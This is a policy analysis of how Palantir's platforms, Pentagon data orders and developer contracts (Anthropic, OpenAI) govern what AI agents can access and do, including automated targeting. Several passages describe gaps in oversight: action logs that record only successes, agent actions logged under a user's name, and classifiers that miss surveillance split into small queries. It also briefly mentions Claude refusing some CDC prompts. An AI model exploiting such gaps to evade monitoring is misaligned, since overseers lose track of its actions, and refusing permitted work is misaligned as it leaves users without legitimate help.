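Every automation has an owner, who takes the place of the invoking user. According to Palantir's *Permissions* page for Automate, the platform evaluates both the condition and the submission criteria with the owner's permissions, and the edit history and audit logs record the owner as the person who made the change. Project-scoped mode can replace the user's permissions with the project's in AIP Logic, but in Automate it affects only who can see the history of past runs, according to Palantir's *Automation history visibility and scope*.

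Running an automation under its owner's identity weakens some of the submission criteria. Suppose Captain Reyes sets up an automation that reassigns a drone whenever a report of enemy movement arrives. The automation always passes the rule about collection managers because she is one, even if she is asleep. Only the rule about the drone's status still checks something that can change between runs. Her name also goes on every reassignment, although she may never have seen the report that triggered it.

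Anyone who edits an automation's condition or effects must first take ownership of it, so later actions run with the new owner's permissions. If somebody disables or deletes the owner's account, the actions stop running. That is a sensible precaution, but it could interrupt a unit's work when an officer moves to another post.

To avoid such interruptions, a customer can make the owner a "service user", an account that belongs to an application instead of a person. Palantir's *Third-party application ownership* recommends this for continuity and central control of permissions. Anyone who later edits the automation must enter the application's credentials. The edit history then shows the service user, so an investigator looking for the person responsible has to work out who set up the automation and who held those credentials.

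Palantir also requires this account to be "unscoped", meaning the application has no extra limit on which parts of the platform it can use. The service user still has only the permissions granted to it. In the forum thread *[SOLVED] Run automations as a 3rd-party user with restricted scope*, a customer who wanted a tighter limit reported that narrowing the scope afterwards caused an error the next time someone updated the automation.

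Palantir offers two main ways to restrain an agent that works alone. The simpler one is to turn off a switch on the action type so that Automate cannot submit it. Palantir's *Action effects* describes this as a setting for actions unsuitable for automation. The other way is to have the automation stage its actions as proposals, which change nothing until a reviewer accepts them. The reviewer can see a preview of the change and a log of the model's reasoning.

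Palantir's *AIP Logic integration with Automate* recommends staging for consequential or ambiguous actions, and warns that without review "an incorrect proposal could update operational data at scale". But open proposals stay visible for only 24 hours, and only to the person who created the automation. If Reyes goes off duty for two days, the officer who relieves her cannot see the agent's proposals, and by the time Reyes returns, the older ones are no longer visible.

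Staging for review is easy to confuse with "staged writes", a feature that Palantir is testing. Palantir's *Staged writes in AIP Logic* describes a function that collects its edits in temporary storage and applies them all when it finishes, without requiring anyone to review them first. An auditor who reads that an agent's edits are "staged" would need to ask which kind the builder meant.

Automate can also run some older Logic functions without an action. Submission criteria belong to action types, so it is unclear what limits the edits these functions make, apart from the owner's permissions. Palantir plans to retire this method, and functions that use staged writes can run in Automate only through an action.

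For the most serious decisions, Palantir's *What is an operational application?* suggests two further controls. "Approvals" sends an action to a designated person for authorisation, and "Checkpoints" records a user's stated purpose before the action goes ahead. Of these controls, Checkpoints comes closest to addressing why someone is acting, but the stated purpose may be untrue or too vague to be useful.

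### What the log records

Supporters of predefined actions can point to the record each action leaves. When logging is on, each submission creates an entry with the time, the user, the action type's version, the objects edited, and any webhooks and notifications triggered. The entry also shows whether someone later reversed the action. A builder can add the input values and a written summary.

Palantir's page on operational applications describes the action log as a record of every submission, but according to Palantir's *Action log*, it records only successful ones. Someone also has to turn logging on for each action type, and the log does not cover anything submitted earlier. If an agent tries to move nine drones it isn't permitted to move and then succeeds with a tenth, the log contains one entry. The failures appear in separate statistics on how often the action succeeds. A customer can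 make the record more complete by requiring a log for every action that edits a given object type, and the platform also keeps an edit history and audit logs.

The log's required entries include the user's identity but not the name of a model or agent, so when Reyes submits an action that her agent filled in, it is logged under her name. A builder could add an input to record whether an agent proposed the change. A military customer would need something like this to track how often its officers accept a model's suggestions.

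### Models hosted outside the platform

Palantir's *Ontology MCP (OMCP)* describes how models hosted outside Palantir's software can use the same data and actions as models running inside it. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is an open standard for connecting AI systems to outside data and tools. With OMCP, an outside agent can discover the object types, action types and query functions in a customer's Ontology. It can then read objects, run queries and submit predefined actions, which let it write data.

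The main limits on the outside agent are permissions and "application restrictions" on what it may use. The restrictions probably work through a list of selected resources. For a related connection, Palantir's *Use AIP Chatbots through Foundry APIs* tells the developer to select every object type, action type and function type the application needs. A careful developer can therefore give an outside agent the same short list of actions that a builder would attach inside the platform.

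Palantir warns customers that using OMCP with a model hosted outside AIP makes their data available to an external client, and tells them to check that this complies with their own policies. Palantir's promises that outside companies won't keep prompts or train on them cover models that customers use through AIP. For a model hosted elsewhere, the customer would need its own agreement with whoever runs the model. On a classified network, an outside agent would also need to run on that network or have an approved connection to it. Whether MSS permits OMCP is not public.

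A similarly named product, Palantir MCP, is for developers. It has more than 70 tools for creating and changing object types, link types and action types, but it cannot write operational data. This makes it the safer of the two for the data themselves. However, a model connected through it can help rewrite the action types that limit every other agent, presumably within the permissions of the developer using it. A predefined action may therefore have been written by a model rather than a person.

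### From an approved target to a weapon

An action type can be narrow, with tested conditions and a complete log, and still have lethal consequences. *Special Report*, an article by Rozouvan (2026) for the defence publication Janes, draws on conversations with Palantir representatives in May. According to the company, parts of the software behind MSS can be automated to the point where a person approves a target and the system connects the sensor to the "effector", the weapon that will strike it. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved targeting information and passed it on using a phone or tablet.

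A Palantir representative gave Rozouvan an example involving Link 16, a data network that NATO aircraft use to exchange tactical information. The platform sends a Link 16 message to an aircraft's fire control computer, and the pilot only has to confirm the engagement by releasing the missile. The representative described this as part of an automated strike "that works". Rozouvan also understood from these conversations that some European militaries are further along than others in connecting sensors to weapons automatically.

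The account relies on a seller's statements to a journalist and a demonstration in London, so it is better evidence of what Palantir offers than of what any military has enabled. The Link 16 example also doesn't require a language model, since ordinary software could send an approved target to the aircraft. But if a customer made that step available as an action type, a builder could attach it to an agent just as they could attach an action that books a truck repair, unless the customer had a rule against it.

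In the Link 16 example, a person can stop the strike at two points: the approval of the target and the release of the missile. A weapon without a pilot would lack the second unless the military added another confirmation. Palantir's Polly Scully told Janes that a human remains in the loop and that the system can adapt, within legal bounds, "to the extent that it [the military] wants to automate targeting".

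## The military's case that the customer should decide what a model may reach

Scully left the armed forces to decide how much to automate, and the Pentagon agrees that the decision is theirs. It argues that whoever has to answer for an operation should also control what the model can read and trigger. If a strike hits the wrong building, the commander who ordered it answers to superiors and possibly to a court, while the company that trained the model probably answers to neither.

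President Trump made the most official version of this argument in June, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He traced public trust in the military to an unbroken chain of command, which runs from the democratic process through civilian and military leaders to the people who carry out a mission. Commanders and agency heads remain accountable at every level for keeping AI use within the Constitution and the law. A company's usage policy has no place in that chain, because nobody elected the people who wrote it and they usually can't see the operation it would interrupt.

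Trump also ordered agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system on which US forces depend. A company also may not materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Suppose a headquarters is planning an evacuation with an agent that reads phone-location data, and the developer decides that this breaks its policy. If the developer could cut off the feed, the planners would lose it when they needed it most, with no time to argue. The Pentagon's position allows a developer to advise on what its model does badly, but not to veto how the military uses it.

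The order covers any "commercial entity", so it applies to integrators as well as developers. If Palantir controls the availability of some model families in MSS, as it does in its commercial product, the Pentagon would have to ensure the company couldn't use that control to withhold a model.

As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. This requirement also covers subcontractors, so it could apply to a developer that sells to the military only through an integrator. An agency head can grant a waiver for up to a year but must report it to two White House advisers within 30 days.

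### The contract term and the orders on data

Five months earlier, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had given orders on both the conditions companies attach to models and the control officials keep over data. In the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on January 9, he told officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment 180 days, until July 8, to put "any lawful use" language, the term Anthropic refused, into every contract the department uses to buy AI services.

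The term takes away a developer's grounds for objecting to a lawful purpose, but it doesn't connect the model to anything. Hegseth dealt with access to data in separate orders, which build on five "data decrees" that the deputy secretary of defense issued in May 2021, in the Department of Defense's *Creating Data Advantage* (2021):

1. Share as much data as possible, because all of it is a resource for the whole department.
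2. List data in the department's federated catalogue, along with the specifications of their interfaces.
3. Provide automated interfaces that outside software can reach and read, using non-proprietary technology.
4. Store data so that they do not depend on particular hardware or software.
5. Protect data with good practice in authentication, access management, encryption and monitoring.

A federated catalogue is a shared index to data that stay with their owners. An Army planner might learn from an Air Force entry that a maintenance dataset exists and how to connect to it, but would still need permission to read it. The third decree is probably the most useful of the five for language models, because a query tool needs an interface that software can call, which a spreadsheet on somebody's hard drive doesn't have.

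The 2021 order uses the phrase "common access to authoritative data" in a passage about senior leaders, who were to work from the same figures. The order is sometimes read as promising equal access, but it gave only the chief data officer access to all of the department's data. That officer was also to help settle disputes over who else should have access.

Hegseth gave every part of the department 30 days to deliver its current catalogue, covering all classification levels, to the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO). He also told the under secretary for intelligence to give intelligence data "parallel treatment". The CDAO may now enforce the decrees by ordering the release of any department data to "cleared users with valid purpose", within security guidelines.

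An official who refuses a CDAO request has seven days to justify the refusal to the under secretary for research and engineering, who will then "remediate or escalate to the Deputy Secretary". Hegseth did not give the data's owner a way to appeal. An Air Force office that is overruled could presumably complain through its superiors, but it has no set procedure or deadline to rely on. The seven-day rule applies only to requests from the CDAO, so a brigade refused data by another unit would first have to persuade the CDAO to take up its case.

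The release power refers to users, and Hegseth did not say whether a model counts as one. The question makes little difference on a platform that runs a model under the permissions of the user who invokes it. An order that gives a hundred officers access to a database also gives access to the agents they run, unless a builder or administrator has blocked those agents from the data. The January orders on who may see data therefore also govern what models may reach, although few of the officials who handle a request may think of them that way.

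Some of what has followed is harmless. In June, the CDAO (2026) cited the January memoranda when it announced that a search tool for the department's policy documents would move to the general-purpose platform GenAI.mil. The office said that over 1.6 million personnel had used GenAI.mil in its first six months and had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents on it. Senior officials cannot have chosen the data sources for each of those agents, so the customer that the Pentagon says should decide will often be whoever built the agent.

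### The Feinberg memorandum

In a memorandum dated March 9, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the department to make MSS a "program of record", a formal program with its own line in the defense budget, by the end of September. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) reported that administration and oversight would pass from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to a program office in the CDAO. Feinberg allowed 30 days for the transfer of oversight, according to a Reuters report in The Business Standard, *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*. The Army took over the contracts.

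Feinberg argued for the change largely on grounds of responsibility. In a passage quoted in DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026), he wrote that the new status would bring rigorous testing and "clear lines of accountability for performance, oversight, and management". But nothing reporters have published from the memorandum assigns the approval of individual feeds or tools. Although outsiders now know which office is responsible for MSS, they can't identify the official who decides whether an agent may query a particular intelligence feed.

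Feinberg also moved the role of authorizing official for MSS and its cloud infrastructure from the geospatial agency to the under secretary for research and engineering. The authorizing official accepts the security risk of running a system and can refuse to let it operate. The same under secretary hears the CDAO's complaints about officials who refuse to share data. Hegseth's strategy also puts the under secretary's office in charge of a monthly "Barrier Removal Board", which can waive any requirement that is not in a statute, including many of the department's own rules on sharing data and approving systems.

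With all of this in one place, a dispute that might otherwise take months can be settled in days. But the office responsible for removing obstacles now also decides whether some of them were there for good reason, and Hegseth has told it to favor speed, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

According to DefenseScoop, Northern Command expected no disruption from the move and Transportation Command had no concerns. Most of the other commands declined to comment or referred questions to the Pentagon. A former senior defense official suspected that the rush had left security flaws but gave no example. DefenseScoop also quoted a former senior official who thought that program status could turn MSS from a place to share information into one from which commanders conduct targeting. That would extend what people, and perhaps agents, can do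 in the system as well as what they can read.

Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology offered some support for leaving such choices to the commands when she told DefenseScoop that MSS had grown so quickly because it had "very little structure". She wondered whether formal status would stifle it, but also thought the system was starting to raise issues on which Congress would want more oversight.

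A customer's freedom to decide also depends on being able to change supplier. Officials from several organisations feared that the Pentagon could become locked into one contractor's software for important functions, according to *Defense Command and Control*, an April 2025 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. Hegseth's strategy partly addresses this by requiring programs to publish interfaces good enough for another company to connect its software without the main contractor's help. If programs comply, the Pentagon could replace a component that limits what it wants to do. If they don't, the integrator may have more say over what a model can reach than any developer would have had through its usage policy.

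### Who can still refuse

A planning staff in the Pacific might want its agent to read a Navy fuel database, intercepts held by the National Security Agency (NSA), and radar reports from Australia. The owner of each source can refuse access, but the January orders put much more pressure on the Navy than on Australia.

The Navy can refuse the planners' request. If the CDAO then takes up the request, the Navy has seven days to justify its refusal to the under secretary. It might succeed by showing that the data are unreliable or that heavy use would slow the ships' own system, but probably not by arguing that fuel is the Navy's own concern.

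The NSA has a stronger position. It is part of the Defense Department, so Hegseth's order on intelligence data covers it, but it is also one of the 18 organisations in the intelligence community, which has its own security requirements and legal authorities. GAO found that the community often does not share its data with the wider department because of these, and that everyone else has to work within its restrictions. Hegseth has no authority over the CIA. Trump's June memorandum goes further than Hegseth could, because it orders the director of national intelligence and several others to begin joint exchanges of AI data and models within 120 days. The exchanges are for missions the agencies share, so they can still argue about which missions qualify.

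No American official can overrule Australia on its own reports. Combatant command officials also told GAO that even if the United States has data-sharing agreements with both Australia and Japan, it can't put them in the same data-sharing environment if they have no agreement with each other. A Japanese liaison officer on the planning staff could therefore be enough to keep the Australian reports out of a shared workspace. An ally might also let American officers read a report and still object to a commercial model reading it.

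American labels also restrict what allies can see. Data tagged NOFORN may not go to any foreigner, and officials told GAO that a secret database critical to cooperation with Australia and Britain carries that tag. Such tags can be hard to remove, even when the people involved agree that sharing would serve American interests.

The authorizing official can also refuse to let a system run or connect. Hegseth wants these officials to accept one another's approvals quickly, a practice called reciprocity, so that a system cleared in one command does not need a new review in the next. The officials mainly review whether the system is secure, and may not consider whether a planning agent needs to know how much fuel a particular ship has.

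Most of these refusals restrict people's access to data, and limit models only as a result. Once the Navy gives the planning staff access to its fuel data, it may have little control over which agents read it. An allowlist like the one in Palantir's commercial product could keep marked data from models, but the data's owner would have to get an administrator to apply it.

### Need to know against closed data stores

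The GAO report provides the best evidence for the Pentagon's complaint about closed data. Between December 2022 and April 2025, its auditors spoke to officials from all 11 combatant commands about CJADC2, the effort to connect the military's sensors, data and commanders. They concluded that overly restrictive classification was a "significant hindrance" to sharing the data commanders need, and the officials they met knew of nobody working on a solution. The team in charge of CJADC2 said the problem was outside its remit. GAO later found a similar obstacle in space operations with allies, according to Defense Daily's *Classification Remains Barrier to DoD Space Information Sharing with Allies*.

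Analysts in many operations centers do what the military calls "swivel chair" analysis, reading data on several screens and typing them into another system by hand because the systems cannot exchange data. Officials at Central Command said that operational and logistics planners used to work separately and then combine their results in documents and slides to see whether a plan was feasible. After the CDAO connected two large data systems, planners could see a supply problem at once and change the plan.

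Central Command also told GAO that the number of targets it could identify and act on in 24 hours had increased tenfold after it adopted tools from one of the CDAO's regular experiments. This is the most striking figure in favour of open data, but the command supplied it, it combines the effects of sharing data and processing data faster, and it doesn't show how many of the targets were the right ones. GAO's examples make a good case that closed data causes delays. It is plausible that closed data also leads to deaths, especially when forces are under attack, but the report has no figures on this.

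The case against opening the data starts with the reasons for keeping it secret. GAO explains that command data often show where forces are at that moment, and that intelligence can reveal how someone collected it. So people with a clearance have traditionally been allowed to see a secret only if they need it for their job, a principle known as need to know. Hegseth kept a form of this principle in the words "valid purpose", but his procedure makes it harder to defend. Officials who refuse a request have a week to justify the refusal in writing to one of the department's most senior people, but they can approve one without writing anything. Over hundreds of requests, many data owners will probably approve access because it is easier.

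Agents make that more serious, because they can search far more of what an owner releases than an officer would have time to read. Officials will also hear far more about the harm from secrecy than the harm from sharing, because a planner who can't get the fuel data will complain the same day, while a leaked source may go unnoticed for months.

Defenders of open data can reply that a database can be opened while some of its records stay restricted. Hegseth's release power is subject to security guidelines, and the fifth decree requires access controls. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of a Line of Effort in the DoD's Implementation* (July 2025), a review of data sharing with allies, describes plans for "data-centric security", which protects the data themselves as well as the network around them. The row filters, markings and classifications in Palantir's commercial product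 protect data in this way. With them, the Navy could put its fuel data on MSS and still hide its submarines' records.

That is a good answer when the obstacle is an office that hoards routine data. It is weaker for intelligence, where two reports that look harmless separately may reveal a source when an agent reads them together. Labels on the individual reports would not prevent this. The approach also depends on accurate labels. If GAO is right that many labels are too strict, an agent that obeys them will often give an officer incomplete information, which may leave the officer less safe even though it better protects the source.

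Hegseth's order doesn't fix those labels either. It lets the CDAO direct an office to release data to people with the right clearance, but it doesn't let the CDAO lower a classification or remove a NOFORN tag. GAO had said that classification policy would need attention from more senior leaders. The order is therefore likely to work best on data that were never very secret. A published count of refusals, and of how many the under secretary overturned, would show whether the order has also loosened the protection of more secret data.

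### The limits that Congress sets

The Pentagon's case relies on law and policy to set the limits that a developer might otherwise impose. But the customer largely controls the policy. Commanders have to follow the department's directive on autonomy in weapons, for example, but the officials above them can rewrite it. In the same June memorandum, the White House gave the department 90 days to update that directive and rescinded an earlier national security memorandum on AI, along with its guidance.

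Statutes are harder to change. The latest defense authorization act in force, the annual law that sets defense policy, is for fiscal year 2026. In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a paper for the Naval Postgraduate School, Courtney treats both the act's binding requirements and Hegseth's demand for speed as things a program manager has to satisfy.

Whether the administration accepts such requirements is in dispute. *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight of the Department*, a War on the Rocks commentary critical of the administration, reports that the administration has responded to some provisions of the 2026 act by denying that Congress has the power to limit it, and has refused outright to follow others. The commentary may overstate this, but if it is even partly right, this conduct weakens the Pentagon's case more than any argument about data, because a developer that gives up its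 own conditions in favour of "any lawful use" is relying on the customer to obey the law.

Congress has been working on further rules for fiscal year 2027. In July, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that a Senate panel had approved provisions on AI and autonomous weapons. The House narrowly passed its version of the bill that month, but Senate Democrats blocked theirs in protest at the war with Iran. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged lawmakers to include robust safeguards. According to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*, the leaders of the two armed services committees were still negotiating a joint text in late November. The talks continued into December, and the Senate panel's rules are not binding until a final version becomes law.

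## The developers' case for keeping some say

Until Congress finishes its bill, a developer that accepts "any lawful use" has to rely on laws that mostly predate language models. Anthropic gave this as one reason for refusing the term. It believed that AI had changed what surveillance of Americans can achieve "in ways that existing law was not written to address", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The order, by Judge Rita Lin, decided one of the company's two lawsuits against the department. For example, a model could search a whole file of purchased phone locations, while an analyst could follow only a few people.

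Developers also claim to know where their models fail. In January, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the Pentagon that his proposed limits were based on an understanding of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that he was not second-guessing how the department runs its operations. Anthropic did not think Claude could reliably conduct lethal autonomous warfare. But the department also has its own evidence, because it and the cloud providers test each new Claude model on prompts that imitate real work before the department uses it. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises those tests. A developer's knowledge of failures gives the military good reason to listen to its warnings, but less reason to let it forbid a use.

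The same model is also safer with some tools than with others, since an officer can check a summary against the report but may not notice a mistaken action in time. Anthropic feared, for example, that using Claude for surveillance could mean "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". This difference between tools is probably the best argument for giving developers a say over which data and tools a model can use, yet developers hardly mention tools in the terms they have published or described in court.

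Finally, developers say they bear part of the responsibility for what their models do. Amodei announced in February that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted. This responsibility is mostly moral, since a developer probably wouldn't have to answer in court for a wrongful strike. It justifies refusing to sell a model more clearly than it justifies controlling the model after the sale. Amodei seems to have accepted this, because he repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

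### Anthropic's two limits

US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the department began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Those partners had to accept a usage policy that Anthropic describes as covering uses "for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready".

By January 2026, Anthropic's policy for military use of Claude was looser than its commercial one. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, it allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. As the court describes them, these prohibitions limit the purposes Claude can be used for but don't bar it from any particular database, tool or network.

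Judge Lin called the policy "a purely contractual limit", because Anthropic could not enforce it technically and could not directly see how the department used the model. The companies that ran the platforms had accepted the policy and controlled the software, so they were better placed to enforce it. But Palantir's Louis Mosley has said that it is for the military customer to decide who may make which decision. How Anthropic's contracts with its partners divided enforcement is not public.

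The dispute began in the autumn of 2025, when the department wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic to replace every restriction with a term allowing it, its contractors and their subcontractors to use the model "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, then spent three months exchanging draft wording.

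Michael says Anthropic's leaders told him at a December 4 meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. He later called this "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions apart from its usage policies. If Michael's account is accurate, though, his objection was fair. A commander under attack can't wait for a company to answer the phone, and the person who answers may not have clearance to hear the facts. Agreeing on classes of exception in advance would have avoided much of this problem.

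On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the term. If it refused, he would either label the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that the company was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. Anthropic refused. On February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon six months to phase it out, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. The government later conceded in court that no statute authorised Hegseth's blanket ban.

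### Two designations and two courts

The department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. The California ruling blocked one designation, and the other is still in force.

The blocked designation relied on section 3252 of title 10, which addresses the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. On August 27, Judge Lin held that the law is aimed at covert acts and does not cover a company that openly insists on contract terms. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a hearing. A department regulation requires the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael wrote the four-page assessment while negotiating with the company. The judge left the department free to choose another supplier. According to National Law Review's *D.C.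 Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, the court issued a permanent injunction.

The surviving designation relies on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product and does not mention an adversary. On September 25, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one. As National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains, the majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks, whatever its motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as writing that the test depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

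Judge Lin called Anthropic's usage policy contractual, while the D.C. Circuit stressed that the company "encodes restrictions into Claude". Both descriptions can be accurate, since a developer may write a rule into a contract and also train a model to refuse some requests. In 2025, for instance, a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic then worked with the agency to fix the problem.

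*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) reports that by the time the D.C. Circuit ruled, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The majority considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. This puts developers in an awkward position, because a limit that exists only in a contract is hard to enforce, but training it into the model gives the government a stronger reason to call the company a risk.

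Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that "manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts, as the words around it in the statute do. Otherwise, she warned, the government could label any contractor that enforces a lawful restriction in good faith. Anthropic made a similar argument in its October 13 petition for rehearing. It claimed that the statute now "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

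The government opposed the petition on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by then. In the meantime, the Pentagon may keep removing Claude from its systems, and contractors may not use it in their work for the department.

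### OpenAI's published terms

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon for classified networks within hours of Trump's order against Anthropic. The conditions in the wording that OpenAI published differ in substance from those the Pentagon had just refused, although Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI strikes deal with Pentagon following Claude blacklisting* called them "functionally identical". The article also reported that the two sides had not yet signed a formal contract.

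OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. But the contract language it quotes begins by permitting "all lawful purposes", a term Anthropic would not accept. The contract bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If the department's policy stopped requiring human control, and no law or regulation required it, that clause would no longer prevent this use.

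OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes cannot loosen it. The published wording supports this most clearly for the department's directive on autonomous weapons, which it cites by date, January 25, 2023. The clause on human control mentions "Department policy" without specifying a version. The point has mattered more since June, when the White House ordered the department to update the autonomous weapons directive.

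On March 2, OpenAI and the department added two sentences on surveillance that prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including through personal data the government has bought. This is the closest any of the published terms come to naming a data source. But the restriction applies only to the purpose, so the department may still feed the same purchased data to the model for something else. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" also mean that the prohibition doesn't cover the case that worried Anthropic, in which a model gathers more about Americans than its user intended.

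The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. This would be the easiest of these terms to carry out in a platform like Palantir's, where an administrator can restrict a model family to particular organisations. OpenAI describes this promise in its announcement, but the contract language it quotes does not include it.

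OpenAI relies more heavily on where the model runs. It allows deployment only in the cloud and not on "edge devices", meaning hardware in the field such as a drone's own computer. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. That is reasonable for a drone that has to keep working when the enemy jams its radio. But restricting where a model runs doesn't by itself restrict its tools. A model in a data center can still request a tool that sends orders to a weapon over a network such as Link 16.

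OpenAI also runs its own "safety stack", which includes classifiers (programs that check the model's use for forbidden content). It claims "full discretion" over these safeguards and says they will let it independently verify that nobody crosses its red lines. It promises to send engineers with security clearances and to keep cleared safety researchers "in the loop". OpenAI does not explain in the announcement whether these employees can see which feeds and tools a customer has connected, or whether they can stop a use they object to. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government breaks the terms.

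Each developer has criticised the other's approach. OpenAI complains that other companies have weakened their technical safeguards and rely mainly on usage policies. Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo that the news site The Information claims to have published. They may both be right, because a usage policy is hard to enforce if the developer can't see how its customer uses the model, and a classifier that sees one request at a time may miss surveillance spread over hundreds of ordinary queries.

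OpenAI's safeguards could also cause it legal trouble. The National Law Review analysis warns that under the D.C. Circuit's reading of FASCSA, a supplier might count as a risk merely because it can push software updates. OpenAI, which keeps the right to update its classifiers, fits that description at least as well as Anthropic does. Under Trump's June memorandum, agencies must also prevent companies from materially changing a system without the government's approval. How this affects the discretion OpenAI claimed in February is not public.

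### Google, SpaceX and the other signatories

Far less is known about the terms that Google, SpaceX (which owns xAI) and the other companies accepted by May. The department's announcement gives only the phrase "lawful operational use", which sets no limits on purpose except those already in law and does not mention data or tools.

OpenAI says that several other frontier developers "generally" share its red lines, but it doesn't name them. But Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. Perhaps some companies hold these limits as internal policy but have not pressed the Pentagon to accept them. OpenAI also asked the department to offer its terms to every AI company, and it is unclear whether any others accepted them.

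| Term | Purpose | Data source | Tools | Place or user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: no mass surveillance of Americans | Limited | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| Anthropic: no lethal autonomous warfare | Limited | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| OpenAI: no deliberate monitoring of Americans | Limited | Purchased personal data, for this purpose only | No limit | No limit |
| OpenAI: no independent direction of weapons where rules require human control | Limited | No limit | No limit | No limit |
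| OpenAI: cloud deployment only | No limit | No limit | No limit | No edge devices |
| OpenAI: new agreement needed for intelligence agencies | No limit | No limit | No limit | Some agencies excluded |
| Signatories of May 2026: "lawful operational use" | Limited by law only | None published | None published | None published |

### Turning a ban on surveillance into settings

A developer might argue that limits on what a model may be used for imply limits on what it may access. If nobody may use a model for mass surveillance, there should be no reason to connect it to the data and tools that mass surveillance needs. But the same data and tools often have permitted uses too.

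In an invented example, a command buys a data broker's file of 40 million phone locations, covering the areas around a base abroad and a base in Virginia. Planners want an agent to show which roads near the foreign base are likely to be crowded during an evacuation. An officer in Virginia wants the agent to list every phone that was near the gate during a protest. Both requests use the same "phone" object type and the same query tool, but only the second looks like the surveillance that the developers want to forbid.

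If the platform works like Palantir's commercial product, several people would have to translate the ban into settings:

1. A lawyer decides what counts as surveillance. OpenAI's clause prohibits "monitoring" but doesn't specify how many people or how many days that takes. The lawyer might decide that no model may return the movements of an individual American.
2. A data engineer separates Americans' phones from everyone else's. The file is unlikely to list nationalities, so she may have to infer them from where each phone spends the night. That means studying people's movements in order to protect them from having their movements studied. It would be simpler to treat every phone in the file as if it belonged to an American.
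3. A person with the right permission puts a marking on the file.
4. An administrator leaves that marking off the list of markings approved for language models.
5. The agent's builder removes the "phone" object type from the query tool. In its place, the builder attaches a function that returns only the number of phones on each stretch of road.

The last step solves most of the problem, because the planners need to know about traffic, not individuals. But the builder can't just run that function on the marked file and pass the counts to the model, because the counts would inherit the marking. Someone with permission to stop the marking from spreading must first approve a table of totals that lists no individual phones.

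The list covers every model family that Palantir provides, so the fourth step would also apply OpenAI's condition to Google's models. It would block users who hold the new marking until they switch to a narrower session.

Even careful settings would leave gaps. The Virginia officer could export a list of phones and upload it to Maven Threads as a document, if the platform let him and the exported file did not carry the marking. He could also ask for counts so narrow that each one described a single house. To prevent that, the builder would need to set a minimum, such as no result for fewer than 50 phones, and someone would have to keep checking the logs.

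All of these people would work for the customer or the integrator. None of the published terms requires them to make these settings or gives the developer a right to inspect the settings. OpenAI's classifiers might catch the request about the protest, since its wording reveals its purpose. They would probably have more trouble catching an officer who asked for the same phones a few at a time without mentioning a protest.

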